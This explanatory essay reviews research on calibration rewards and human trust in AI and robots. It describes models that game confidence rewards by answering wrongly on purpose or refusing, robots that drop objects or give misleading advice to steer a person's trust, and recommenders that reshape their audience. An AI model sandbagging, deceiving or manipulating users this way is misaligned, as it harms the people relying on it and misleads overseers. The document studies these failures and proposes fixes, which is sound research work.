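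Without any reward for correctness, the best expected reward for an honest attempt is −p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem. This is negative whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. Even on a problem the model would solve 95% of the time, an honest attempt loses 0.0475 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing. The penalty is small, but nothing in the reward offsets it, which explains how accuracy on the easy BigMath problems could collapse.

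The break-even point of one half also explains much of the pattern at k = 2. When trained on correctness alone, the model answered fewer than half of the medium and hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified correctly, and more than half of the easy ones. The formula applies to each question separately, and some easy questions presumably also had a p below one half. On DeepMath, the model's success rates were 53%, 39% and 42% across the three difficulty levels, all close to or below the break-even point, and it lost nearly all its accuracy. On the original HotpotQA questions, where it had been right 66% of the time, it lost less than one percentage point.

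On BigMath, the model solved only 32% of the hard problems, so at k = 2 it should have earned more reward by answering them wrongly, yet its accuracy barely changed. The formula identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training doesn't always find it. Perhaps honest attempts earned enough reward on the other BigMath problems that the model never learned to treat the hard ones differently. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when hacking occurs to future work. Until someone answers it, a normal accuracy figure after one training run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

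They also prove a general version of the condition on k. For any reward that makes honest confidence optimal, the slope of the best expected reward at p is f(p) − g(p), where f(p) and g(p) are the rewards for a right and a wrong answer given with confidence p. As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises, so the difference is smallest when confidence is close to zero. A designer therefore only needs to check that, at almost no confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With the Brier score at weight k, the right answer earns 1 − k there and the wrong one earns 0.

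### How much correctness has to count

Damani and colleagues had already proved that k = 1 is safe. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. They showed that for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right, and that among answers with accurate confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Both results follow from the formula above, because at k = 1 the best expected reward is p², which increases with p.

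The result extends to other proper scoring rules if they are bounded. Let S(c, 1) be the penalty on confidence c when the answer is right and S(c, 0) the penalty when it is wrong. The difference S(c, 1) − S(c, 0) must stay below some number λ, and the reward for correctness must be large enough to cover that difference. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough.

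In the experiments, the combined reward reduced accuracy only slightly. The model trained with it answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained on correctness alone, while calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On a group of mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 72.7% compared with 72.9%, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The model's confidence also became informative on the passage questions, where the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 50% to 69%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, calibration error was still 0.21, so a safe reward doesn't guarantee good calibration outside the training material.

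The logarithmic score fails the condition. It penalises a right answer by −ln(c) and a wrong one by −ln(1 − c), so the difference is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. However large the reward for a right answer, a right answer given with low enough confidence scores less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. The log score is proper, and forecasters have long used it, but a weather forecaster can't change the weather to improve her score, whereas a language model can choose to answer wrongly.

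Tan and colleagues calculate that, with a correctness reward of 1 and the full log score, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its probability p of answering correctly is below about 0.65. This threshold is higher than the one for the doubled Brier score, and the losses on HotpotQA-Modified were correspondingly larger at every level of difficulty.

The usual repair is clipping, which means not letting the stated confidence go all the way to 0 or 1. The log penalty then has a maximum, and a large enough reward for correctness can cover it. If ε is the lowest confidence the model can state and k is the weight on the log score, the condition becomes

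k ln((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ 1

Clipping alone is not enough, because the weight k must also be small. The models in these experiments stated confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the researchers converted so that the lowest possible value, ε, was 1/202, or about 0.5%. For that ε the logarithm is about 5.3, so k can be at most about 0.19. The run with a weight of 1 exceeded this limit and failed even though its confidence was bounded. The run with a weight of 1/ln(202), which is just under 0.19, kept its accuracy on all four sets of questions. To keep k at 1, a designer would have to forbid any confidence below 27%, and users would then get no warning about the model's worst answers.

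Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, ran into the same failure when they trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and then comment on their own solutions. When they added a clipped log score to the correctness reward, training frequently ended with a model that stated extremely low confidence and refused to answer. In their sample, the problem was to find the smallest a + b for positive integers a and b with 3a < b and a² + ab + b² = (b + 3)² + 27. The equation forces a = 6, so the answer is 25. The model replied that it didn't recognise the equation, gave "Unable to determine" as its answer and stated a confidence of 0.001.

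Pavlenko and colleagues' fix keeps the scoring rule but restricts which text it trains. Ordinarily, a single reward adjusts everything the model wrote, so a bad calibration score also makes the solution less likely. They split each output into a solution and a confidence report. The correctness reward adjusts only the solution, and the calibration score adjusts only the report. With this separation, the log score caused no visible reward hacking. After 1,024 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.7% of a standard set of mathematics problems, with a calibration error of 0.03. The method needs a clear boundary between the two parts, which ordinary prose may not have, since a phrase like "this probably means" belongs to both.

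A reward that never gives a wrong answer more than a right one can still give them the same amount. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search for information before answering. They noticed that at k = 1 the lowest reward for a right answer and the highest reward for a wrong one are both zero. They worried that this overlap would make training unstable, so they tried a weight of 1/3. They also designed a second reward, which gives 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) for a right answer and −β₂c² for a wrong one. Right answers then get at least 1 and wrong answers get at most 0, which closes what they call the "safe failure" loophole. They report that the second reward kept accuracy competitive and that their training cut calibration error by up to 68%.

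The algebra supports their concern about weak incentives, though k = 1 is safe in theory. Suppose a model could improve from 10% to 20% on a hard question. Its best expected reward would rise by 0.10 if only correctness counted, by 0.077 at k = 1/3 and by just 0.03 at k = 1. Lower weights therefore leave more incentive to improve on hard questions. The second reward makes honest confidence optimal only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by claiming a confidence of two thirds.

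### The link to abstention

A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence isn't obviously misbehaving, since people often complain that language models make things up when they should admit ignorance. Whether the refusals in these experiments count as failures depends on how often a model should decline to answer.

Adam Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose a scoring scheme that settles this in advance, which Tan and colleagues restate. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. With t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. A model that is right with probability p and attempts the question can expect

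p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

At t = 0.5, the model should abstain whenever p is below one half. The doubled Brier score produces the same rule, because deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence scores better than a real attempt when p is below one half. In this sense, Brier-score hacking is abstention at a threshold that nobody chose. Someone who sets k = 2 to get better calibration also rewards the model for not attempting any question it would probably get wrong, and setting k = 10 extends this to every question where p is below 90%.

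The scheme also gives an intuitive reason why some rewards are safe. Suppose the model takes the quiz at every threshold t between 0 and 1, answering wherever t is below its stated confidence c and abstaining elsewhere. At each threshold, an honest model's expected score is the larger of 0 and (p − t)/(1 − t), which never falls as p rises. The average over all thresholds therefore can't fall either, however the designer weights them. Building on other researchers' work, Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that makes honest confidence optimal and never penalises ability is a weighted sum of such quizzes, plus constants that don't favour wrong answers.

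The combined reward of Damani and colleagues is one of these. If the weight on threshold t is 2(1 − t), a right answer earns the sum of the weights up to c, which is 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)². A wrong answer loses the sum of 2t up to c, which is c². These are the rewards at k = 1. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a different safe reward, which emphasizes high thresholds more and so punishes overconfidence more severely.

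That second reward is safe in theory, and the model trained with it was well calibrated on BigMath. But on DeepMath the model solved only 33% of the easy problems, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone. One possible explanation is again a weak incentive on hard questions. Under this reward, improving accuracy from 10% to 20% raises the best expected reward by only 0.016, about half as much as at k = 1.

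Deliberate abstention is still reasonable where wrong answers do damage. Tan and colleagues show how to subtract constants from a safe reward so that trying harder increases the reward only above a threshold the designer chooses. Abstaining also lets a system choose its tasks, which can make its record look better than it should, so designers who permit it should state the threshold openly.

### Total failure, partial failure and levelling

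A system can also make trust accurate by levelling, which means making itself equally good at every task. A single level of trust is then correct for all tasks, so the user doesn't have to learn when to rely on the system. In the running example, the system can level itself at 50% by answering five out of nine easy tasks properly and giving nonsense for the rest.

The table compares this failure with the others. It assumes that the system states its true success rate for each kind of task, and that the user believes that rate and relies on the system whenever it is more likely than she is to be right. The two combined rewards are averages per task.

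| | Best effort | Levelled at 50% | Always wrong | Wrong on all hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on easy and hard tasks | 90%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Mean squared gap within each kind of task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Correctness minus 3 times the Brier score | 0.19 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.315 |
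| Tasks that end right, user alone right on 65% | 77.5 | 65 | 65 | 77.5 |
| Tasks that end right, user alone right on 45% | 70 | 50 | 45 | 67.5 |

The gap is zero in all four columns, even when someone measures it separately for easy and hard tasks. The Brier score is lowest for the system that is always wrong. Subtracting it once from correctness puts best effort first, and subtracting it three times puts the system that fails every hard task first. (At a weight of 2, that system would tie with best effort, because the hard tasks sit exactly at the break-even point of one half.)

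Levelling at 50% leaves the user with 65 tasks right, as many as she would get right without the system. The general warning also left her with 65, but it left a measurable gap between how good the system was on the easy tasks and how good she thought it was. Levelling makes the system as bad as she thinks it is, so no measure of the gap can detect the loss.

The shape of the reward may explain why none of the experiments above produced levelling. Under any reward that makes honest confidence optimal, the best expected reward is a convex function of the success probability, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Over the range from zero to the model's full ability, the best expected reward is therefore highest at one of the two ends. A model rewarded this way should do its best on a question or fail it completely, and has no reason to aim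 for a success rate in between.

A system trained only to reduce the gap between a user's trust and its success rate has an incentive to level its performance across tasks if the user can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. If her trust is 0.7 on every task, the system can remove the gap on both kinds by succeeding 70% of the time on each. It might do this by getting better at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. If it can't improve, it can level its success rate at 50%, and the gap will close once her trust falls to match.

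The last column of the table is less clear-cut. A user who is right on 65% of tasks alone loses nothing when the system fails every hard task, because she was already doing those herself. If she couldn't previously tell easy tasks from hard ones, she would gain, since "Unknown" tells her which ones to do herself, and her total would rise from 70 to 77.5. But a user who is right only 45% of the time would have done better with the system's real attempts at hard tasks, and she gets 67.5 right instead of 70. The best abstention threshold for each user is her own success rate, because the score of Kalai and colleagues is then proportional to what she gains by relying on the system. A threshold set by an arbitrary choice of k would match her success rate only by chance.

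All of this depends on the user believing the stated confidence. If she ignores it and keeps assigning every answer a 0.7 chance of being right, a system that is always wrong and always states zero has a perfect Brier score in training but a gap of 0.7 between her trust and its accuracy in use. There is good reason to doubt that users would believe the number, since Berger and colleagues found that people often reject an AI's answer even when it is right. The experiments show that training can improve a calibration score by making answers less accurate. They don't measure anyone's trust, and an objective that scored the user's belief directly would need its own version of the condition on k.

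## Robots that fail or mislead on purpose to set a person's trust

A language model that answers wrongly to make its stated confidence accurate changes its own success rate. When a person watches a system fail, the failure also changes what she believes about the system, so a system that can predict this change can fail in order to cause it. Two groups of robotics researchers have computed plans that do this. In one group's plan, a robot drops bottles so that a person will stop it from handling a wine glass. In the other's, a robot gives bad advice because its model of its partner predicts that he will do the opposite. "On purpose" here means only that a planning program selected the failure because it calculated that failing would yield a higher total reward.

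### A robot that clears a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot arm and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object herself. The team earns these points:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
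|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot succeeds with probability b, letting it take the glass is worth 3b − 9(1 − b), or 12b − 9. This is positive only when b is above 0.75. The break-even point for the can is two thirds, and failing with a sealed bottle carries no penalty.

The planning program uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the person's trust, a number θ from 1 to 7. The program keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates it when the robot succeeds or fails and when the person intervenes or doesn't. It then picks the robot's next action based on the points the team can expect over the whole task.

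To do this it needs to know how trust changes and how trust affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues estimated both from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and answered a trust questionnaire by Bonnie Muir after every move. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or dipped slightly when the person stepped in. A failure did more damage when trust was high. The model of behaviour has two steps:

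belief that the robot will succeed with an object = S(γθ + η)

probability of letting it try = S(expected points from letting it try)

S is the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability, and γ and η have separate values for each object. In this model, a person can expect more of the robot with a bottle than with a glass, but both expectations depend on the same θ. The model fitted people's choices only a little better than one that ignored trust (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), even though it had more adjustable parameters.

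In the human studies, the robot never failed. Chen and colleagues compared their planner with a short-sighted one that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-based planner started with the bottles, which people let it handle even when they trusted it little, and took the glass last. In an online study of 201 people, those with the trust-based planner stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a study of 20 people with a real robot, those with the trust-based planner stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Teams with the trust-based planner scored significantly more points in both studies.

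Every success in these studies was real, and people had trusted the robot too little, so this easy-first order raised their trust toward the right level. But a success with a bottle is weak evidence about a glass, and the same order could have led people to trust the robot with a glass it would break. The planner avoids this only because its reward penalizes breaking the glass. When Chen and colleagues set the robot's chance of dropping the glass to 90%, the planner had it reach for the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was most likely to step in.

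The number of interventions differed significantly between the two planners, but average trust over the task did not. A designer who tracked only average trust would have missed the effect of the order on interventions.

### Dropping bottles to protect a glass

Chen and colleagues next gave the planner the option of failing deliberately with any object. They kept the 90% chance of dropping the glass and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The resulting plan starts with the can to test the person's trust. If she steps in, the planner infers that her trust is already low, and the robot can go for the glass without any deliberate failures. If she doesn't, the planner infers that her trust is high. The robot then drops the bottles on purpose, so she is likely to take over when it reaches for the glass.

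Dropping bottles on purpose can raise the robot's expected score. A real attempt at the glass loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), while an intervention scores zero. Dropping three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in for the glass. If bottles had kept their original value of 1 point each, the increase would have to be at least 38 percentage points, which suggests why the researchers lowered the value.

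Chen and colleagues computed this plan and ran it 10,000 times on simulated people, but did not try it on real ones. Its mean reward was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant and supports their conclusion that more trust is not always better. The comparison doesn't show how much the deliberate failures contributed, because it isn't with a robot that maximised reward without them.

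The trick also depends on the program using a single value, θ, for the person's trust. No action lowers her trust in the robot's handling of the glass alone, so the program lowers θ, which reduces her expectations for every object. Suppose she first thinks the robot has a 90% chance of moving each object successfully, and the dropped bottles reduce her estimate to 30%. But the robot always succeeds with bottles and cans when it tries.

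| | Before the bottles fall | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust, for every object | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gap for the glass (robot able 10% of the time) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gap for each bottle and the can (able 100% of the time) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mean squared gap over the five objects | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Does she let it take the glass? | Yes | No |

The change that makes her trust roughly right for the glass also makes it badly wrong for the other four objects, so she makes a better decision about the glass but her beliefs are worse overall. The next time they cleared a table together, she would probably take the can away from the robot, even though it handles cans perfectly well. The simulation doesn't count this harm because it ends when the table is clear.

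People's trust in a robot varies by task. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a robot that either succeeded at two household tasks or failed at both, then asked how much they trusted it with others. Some tasks involved picking up objects, and the rest involved moving around a room. On a 7-point scale, trust in a new task differed from trust in the one people had watched by 0.28 points if both were of the same type, and by 1.78 if they were not. Scores on Muir's general trust questionnaire had a correlation of about 0.93 with trust in tasks similar to those people had watched, but only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in the other type. Soh and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the table-clearing robot, conclude that trust is "more than a simple scalar quantity" and name the earlier model as one that treated it as a single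 quantity.

This is a bigger problem for the model than for the trick. Bottles and glasses are both things to pick up, so a failure with one should affect trust in the other, and a robot that can't lift a bottle seems unlikely to manage a wine glass. One participant reasoned this way, doubting that the robot could follow a moving person after it had failed to get round a stationary object. Distrust may spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but the result was not statistically significant. Trust gained from a success clearly spreads more readily to easier tasks. In the same study's driving simulation, people who had watched a successful manoeuvre gave an easier one a rating 1.25 points away from it, and a harder one a rating 2.43 points away. Succeeding at easy tasks is therefore a slow way for a robot to earn trust on a hard one, though failing at them may lose that trust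 quickly.

### The defence that the arm could not speak

Chen and colleagues defend deliberate failure on two grounds. Their robot arm could not speak, so it could not warn that it might drop the glass, as a human teammate could. The team also did better when the robot failed on purpose.

A robot that can't speak can still show its limits more clearly than by simply failing. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, programmed a simulated robot to show through movement alone what it was trying to do and why it couldn't. When a cup is too heavy, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift, then relaxes and repeats the movement twice. The researchers showed 120 people videos of one of five tasks, in which the robot either moved expressively like this or just repeated its failed action. With the expressive movement, 95% correctly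 identified the robot's goal, compared with 60% for repeated failure. People also ranked the correct cause of the failure higher in a list of five, at 2.0 on average instead of 3.0.

The method does not cover the wine glass, because it is meant for tasks in which the hand gets stuck, such as lifting something too heavy or pushing a shelf that won't move. Kwon and colleagues say it cannot express trouble with grasping. A robot could warn the person in other ways. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) lists verbal, visual, audible and physical cues for reducing excessive trust, and a red light on the arm would need no voice. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) suggests that a factory robot could move its arm slightly before a handover to prompt a co-worker to prepare, though its own tests are traffic simulations without human participants. The planner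 for the table could not have chosen any of these, since its only actions were to reach for an object and succeed or fail. It also could not leave the glass on the table for the person, because the task continued until every object was gone.

The claim that the team did better holds only against a robot that maximised trust. A person who moved all five objects herself would score zero, which is better than −1.36. A person who knew what the robot could do with each object would let it move the bottles and the can, move the glass herself, and score 2.9. Real choices are noisier, but under the model's own formula for how people choose, a person with accurate beliefs about each object would still score about 2.3. Deliberate failure therefore achieves only a small part of the improvement that a clear signal about the glass would bring.

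In the running example, failing on purpose harms the user. Suppose she thinks the system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, and it deliberately fails ten easy tasks to bring her trust below 0.65. She does the other 90 herself and gets 58.5 right, fewer than the 70 she would get by relying on the system throughout or the 65 she would get after a general warning. Failing on purpose can help only when failures on easy tasks do little harm and failures on hard ones do a great deal, as with sealed bottles and a wine glass.

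Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, tested something close to deliberate failure on ten volunteers, who worked with a virtual robot to keep a pendulum balanced on a cart. In half of the trials, the robot helped throughout. In the other half, it unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person to take over, because its reward included the person's involvement as well as the balance. People did take over more, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They also wrongly doubted that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright, rating this 3.45 on average on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the helpful version, yet they felt that they understood the two versions about equally well. These people inferred that the robot had a different goal, while the person at the table is supposed to infer that it is clumsy. A planner that uses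 deliberate failure therefore has to predict which explanation people will settle on.

The signal also stops working if people know about it. Losey and Sadigh calculate an example in which a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Each can carry two plates per round and would rather the other did the carrying. If the person takes the robot's behaviour at face value, it brings one plate and stops. She concludes that carrying takes it a lot of effort and brings two herself, which raises the robot's payoff from 2.4 to 2.8 and cuts hers from 4 to 2. But if she allows that the robot may be acting for effect, and has good reason to think that carrying takes it little effort, she isn't misled, and the robot's best plan is to carry all four plates. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them. If a robot regularly dropped bottles on purpose, people would eventually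 come to expect deception, and they would then learn less from its accidental failures too.

### Misleading advice for a contrary partner

A robot can also lower trust by giving bad advice. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot and a person who search 15 sites for threats. The robot enters each site first, estimates the danger and advises its partner whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. The researchers assign a health loss and a time cost to each outcome. Weighted as in their simulation (1 for health and 0.2 for time), these give the following total costs:

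| | Partner wears gear | Partner goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat at the site | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The partner follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to his trust, T. When he doesn't follow it, his behavior depends on the model. In the disuse model, he ignores the robot and relies on an earlier, rougher estimate of the danger. In the reverse-psychology model, he does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research for the reverse-psychology model, but that research is about how people treat one another, and it is an open question whether they treat robots the same way.

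At a site with a 10% chance of a threat, wearing gear loses 51.1 points on average and going without loses 16.4, so honest advice is to go without. If T is one third and the partner is contrary, he follows this advice one time in three and wears the gear otherwise, for an expected loss of 39.5 points. If the robot tells him to wear the gear, he does so one time in three and goes without otherwise, for an expected loss of 28.0. Misleading him therefore lowers the expected loss by 11.6 points. For any T, the reduction is (1 − 2T) × 34.7, which is positive whenever T is below one half.

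The advice also affects the next site. The model computes trust as α/(α + β), adding 10 to α when the robot's advice matches what the partner finds and 20 to β when it doesn't, because people react more strongly to failures. With α at 50 and β at 100, trust starts at one third. Advice to wear gear at this site will be wrong nine times in ten, and when it is, trust falls to 0.29. At a second site with the same danger, misleading the partner would then save 14.3 points. If the robot had been honest, trust would probably have risen to 0.38, and misleading him would save only 8.7. Misleading the partner once therefore increases the gain from misleading him again. When trust is above about one half, honest advice both scores better and builds trust.

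Guo and colleagues call this manipulation, and they corrected it by giving the robot a bonus reward for actions that gain trust. The bonus is 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)) at site k, so it starts at 30 points and has almost vanished by the last site. At the 10% site, honest advice earns the bonus 90% of the time and misleading advice 10% of the time. At the first site this gives honesty an advantage of 24 points, which is more than the 11.6 that misleading the partner saves. By the fourth site the advantage is down to 7.6, and if his trust were still one third, misleading him would again bring a higher short-term reward. By then, early honesty is meant to have raised his trust enough that this is no longer the case.

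The researchers simulated 10,000 missions under each set of conditions. The results below are for a robot that plans for a contrary partner and has sensors no better than the earlier estimate.

| Starting trust | What the partner really does when he distrusts the advice | Score without bonus | Score with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | The opposite | −791 | −842 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
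| 0.33 | Uses his own judgement | −803 | −762 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.67 | The opposite | −816 | −818 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.67 | Uses his own judgement | −744 | −725 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

When trust started high, the bonus barely lowered the score of a team with a contrary partner. When trust started low, it lowered the score by 51 points, or about 6%, and by 65 points with better sensors. There the bonus mostly kept trust from falling rather than raising it, since the final value of 0.35 is barely above the starting one.

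The bonus improved the score wherever the robot was wrong about its partner. Misleading advice works only on someone who does the opposite of what the robot advises, and it hurts a partner who sometimes follows the advice and otherwise decides for himself. A robot that correctly planned for this second kind of partner scored −727 from low initial trust without the bonus, and it had no reason to mislead him. The manipulation therefore comes from the assumption about the partner at least as much as from the reward. There is little evidence that people do the opposite of what a robot advises, so the bonus looks like a precaution with little downside.

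The bonus in these simulations is meant to gain trust, but it rewards the robot whenever its advice turns out to be right. This is equivalent to rewarding gains in trust in this model, because only correct advice can raise trust. A robot that talks can also maintain trust through what it says after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how trust changes after a delivery robot fails and comments on the failure. High trust stayed high with probability 0.88 if the robot denied the failure and 0.83 if it gave a detailed explanation. The explanation had some chance of restoring low trust, while the denial had none. A bonus for trust itself would favour denial with users who already trust the robot, so it is safer to reward correct advice directly.

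A follow-up, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, limits what such a bonus can cost. Its size at each step is

γΦ(trust after the step) − Φ(trust before it)

Here Φ is a function that the designer chooses and γ is the rate at which the planner discounts later rewards. Over a mission of N sites, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^N Φ(final trust) − Φ(initial trust) because the intermediate terms cancel. The robot therefore can't gain by repeatedly lowering trust and rebuilding it. The designer can also cap the loss in task reward at a chosen amount, ε, by limiting how much Φ varies across the possible final states. In the simulation, the robot at the first site saw a 6% chance of a threat. With ε at zero it still misled distrustful partners, with ε at 30 it was honest across a wider range of trust, and with ε at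 300 it was honest in most cases. A designer who wants more honesty therefore has to accept a larger possible loss in task reward.

### What a calibration objective would have changed

Neither robot was rewarded for accurate trust. Chen and colleagues describe their planner as calibrating trust to the robot's abilities, but its reward counted only objects moved and broken. The scouting robot's original reward counted only injuries and time. Both planners influenced trust because it affected what people did next. Neither was gaming a calibration objective, so leaving out such an objective does not prevent manipulation. Any planner that can predict how its actions change someone's trust has a reason to influence that trust when doing so helps with the task.

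Whether a calibration objective would have discouraged the dropped bottles depends on how the designer measures R. If R is what the robot can do with each object when it tries, the objective penalizes the trick, since the mean squared gap in the illustration above rises from 0.14 to 0.40. But designers usually have only a record of what the system did. By the end of the task, the robot has succeeded with the can and dropped three bottles, so its recorded success rate is 25%, and the person's trust is 30%. Judged by the record, her trust is almost perfectly calibrated, because the robot's deliberate failures lowered both its success rate and her trust.

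The scouting robot raises the same difficulty. If a fraction r of its advice is right, trust in the model eventually settles at r/(2 − r), which equals r only when the advice is always right or always wrong. A robot that misleads its partner every time therefore ends up with trust as accurate as that of a robot that never does. A contrary partner, who does the opposite of advice he distrusts, even makes the same choices with either robot, because there are only two options. The calibration gap is the same for both robots, although a partner who lost patience and went back to his own judgement would lose a useful adviser only if the robot was the one that is always right.

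A calibration objective can also create deliberate failures where a task reward would not. In their follow-up, Guo and colleagues sketch, but do not simulate, a bonus that rewards the robot when trust moves closer to a target value and penalises it when trust moves away. Suppose the target is 0.6, perhaps because the robot's honest advice is right 60% of the time, and the partner's trust is 0.67, with α at 100 and β at 50. Correct advice would raise his trust to 0.69, and the robot would be penalised. Wrong advice would lower it to 0.59, and the robot would be rewarded. At this level of trust, a robot rewarded only for avoiding injuries and saving time would have told him the truth.

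## Steering users toward tasks the system finds easy

A system can also close the gap by changing the mix of tasks it gets. In the running example, suppose the user's trust is 0.9 on every task, which is 0.2 too high on average. If she stops giving it the 50 hard tasks, the gap falls to zero, even though the system has not improved and she has learned nothing about where it fails.

A system can steer users toward easy tasks by declining hard requests, by suggesting topics it handles well, or by changing its users until their behaviour is easier to predict. It can also understate its confidence, so that users take hard tasks elsewhere. The table-clearing robot also started with easy objects, but it still had to deal with the glass, whereas a system that steers its users may never face the hard tasks.

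### A recommender that changes its audience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this incentive in a simulated news recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts which article a user will click. The recommender can raise its score by learning more about its users or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The simulation doesn't model trust, but a calibration objective has the same weakness if it counts only the cases that arise.

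The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something that suits her interests. Users of her type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article's topic, and their interest in that topic grows slightly. So the audience shifts towards users who like what the recommender shows, and users' tastes shift towards it too.

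The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict each click. This training did not reward it for making later users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues compared this method with population-based training, which adds an outer loop. Twenty recommenders learned in parallel, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps the outer loop replaced the four least accurate with copies of the four most accurate. A recommender that happened to push its users in a predictable direction could score well and be copied, even though no single training step rewarded the pushing.

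Over 20 trials, the outer loop made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and moved those interests further from where they started. But among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop produced more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and it produced less change below that. This pattern also required a roughly even mix of users at the start and loyalty that changed faster than interests.

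Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the simulation. Recommenders without the outer loop changed their users too, and the audience typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The experiment shows that a training method can speed up and enlarge such a shift, but it can't show how large it would be on a real platform.

### Training methods that bring out the incentive

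A simpler test by the same researchers helps explain the result. A learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point to the next reward. The researchers told the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it gives up current reward to make the future easier.

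Ordinary learners defected, as intended. With population-based training they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. One reason is that an outer loop can select for results over a longer period than a single step. Another is that a learner cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it tends to have a higher reward when the outer loop compares scores. The second reason may explain why cooperation appeared even when copying happened after every step.

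Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, led to mostly cooperative play in 10 of 30 runs. This result depended on carefully chosen starting conditions, without which the learner always defected. Still, setting a learner to ignore future rewards does not guarantee that it will ignore them.

Developers may create an outer loop without calling it one. Suppose they release several versions of an assistant, measure the calibration gap on the requests users make, and keep the version with the smallest gap. They could end up choosing a version because it discouraged hard requests. This could happen without anyone intending it or the assistant planning it.

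### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next learner, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping cut cooperation to near the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every step. No Q-learning run with swapping became mostly cooperative.

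Swapping did not work in the recommender. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without it, swapping mainly made learning worse. The researchers attribute this to the copies growing apart after starting with the same users, so that the best recommendations in one copy were no longer the best in another. Groups of real users differ from the outset, so swapping looks unpromising for a deployed assistant. It also removes only the reward for changing users, and an ordinary recommender can still change them as a side effect.

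### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

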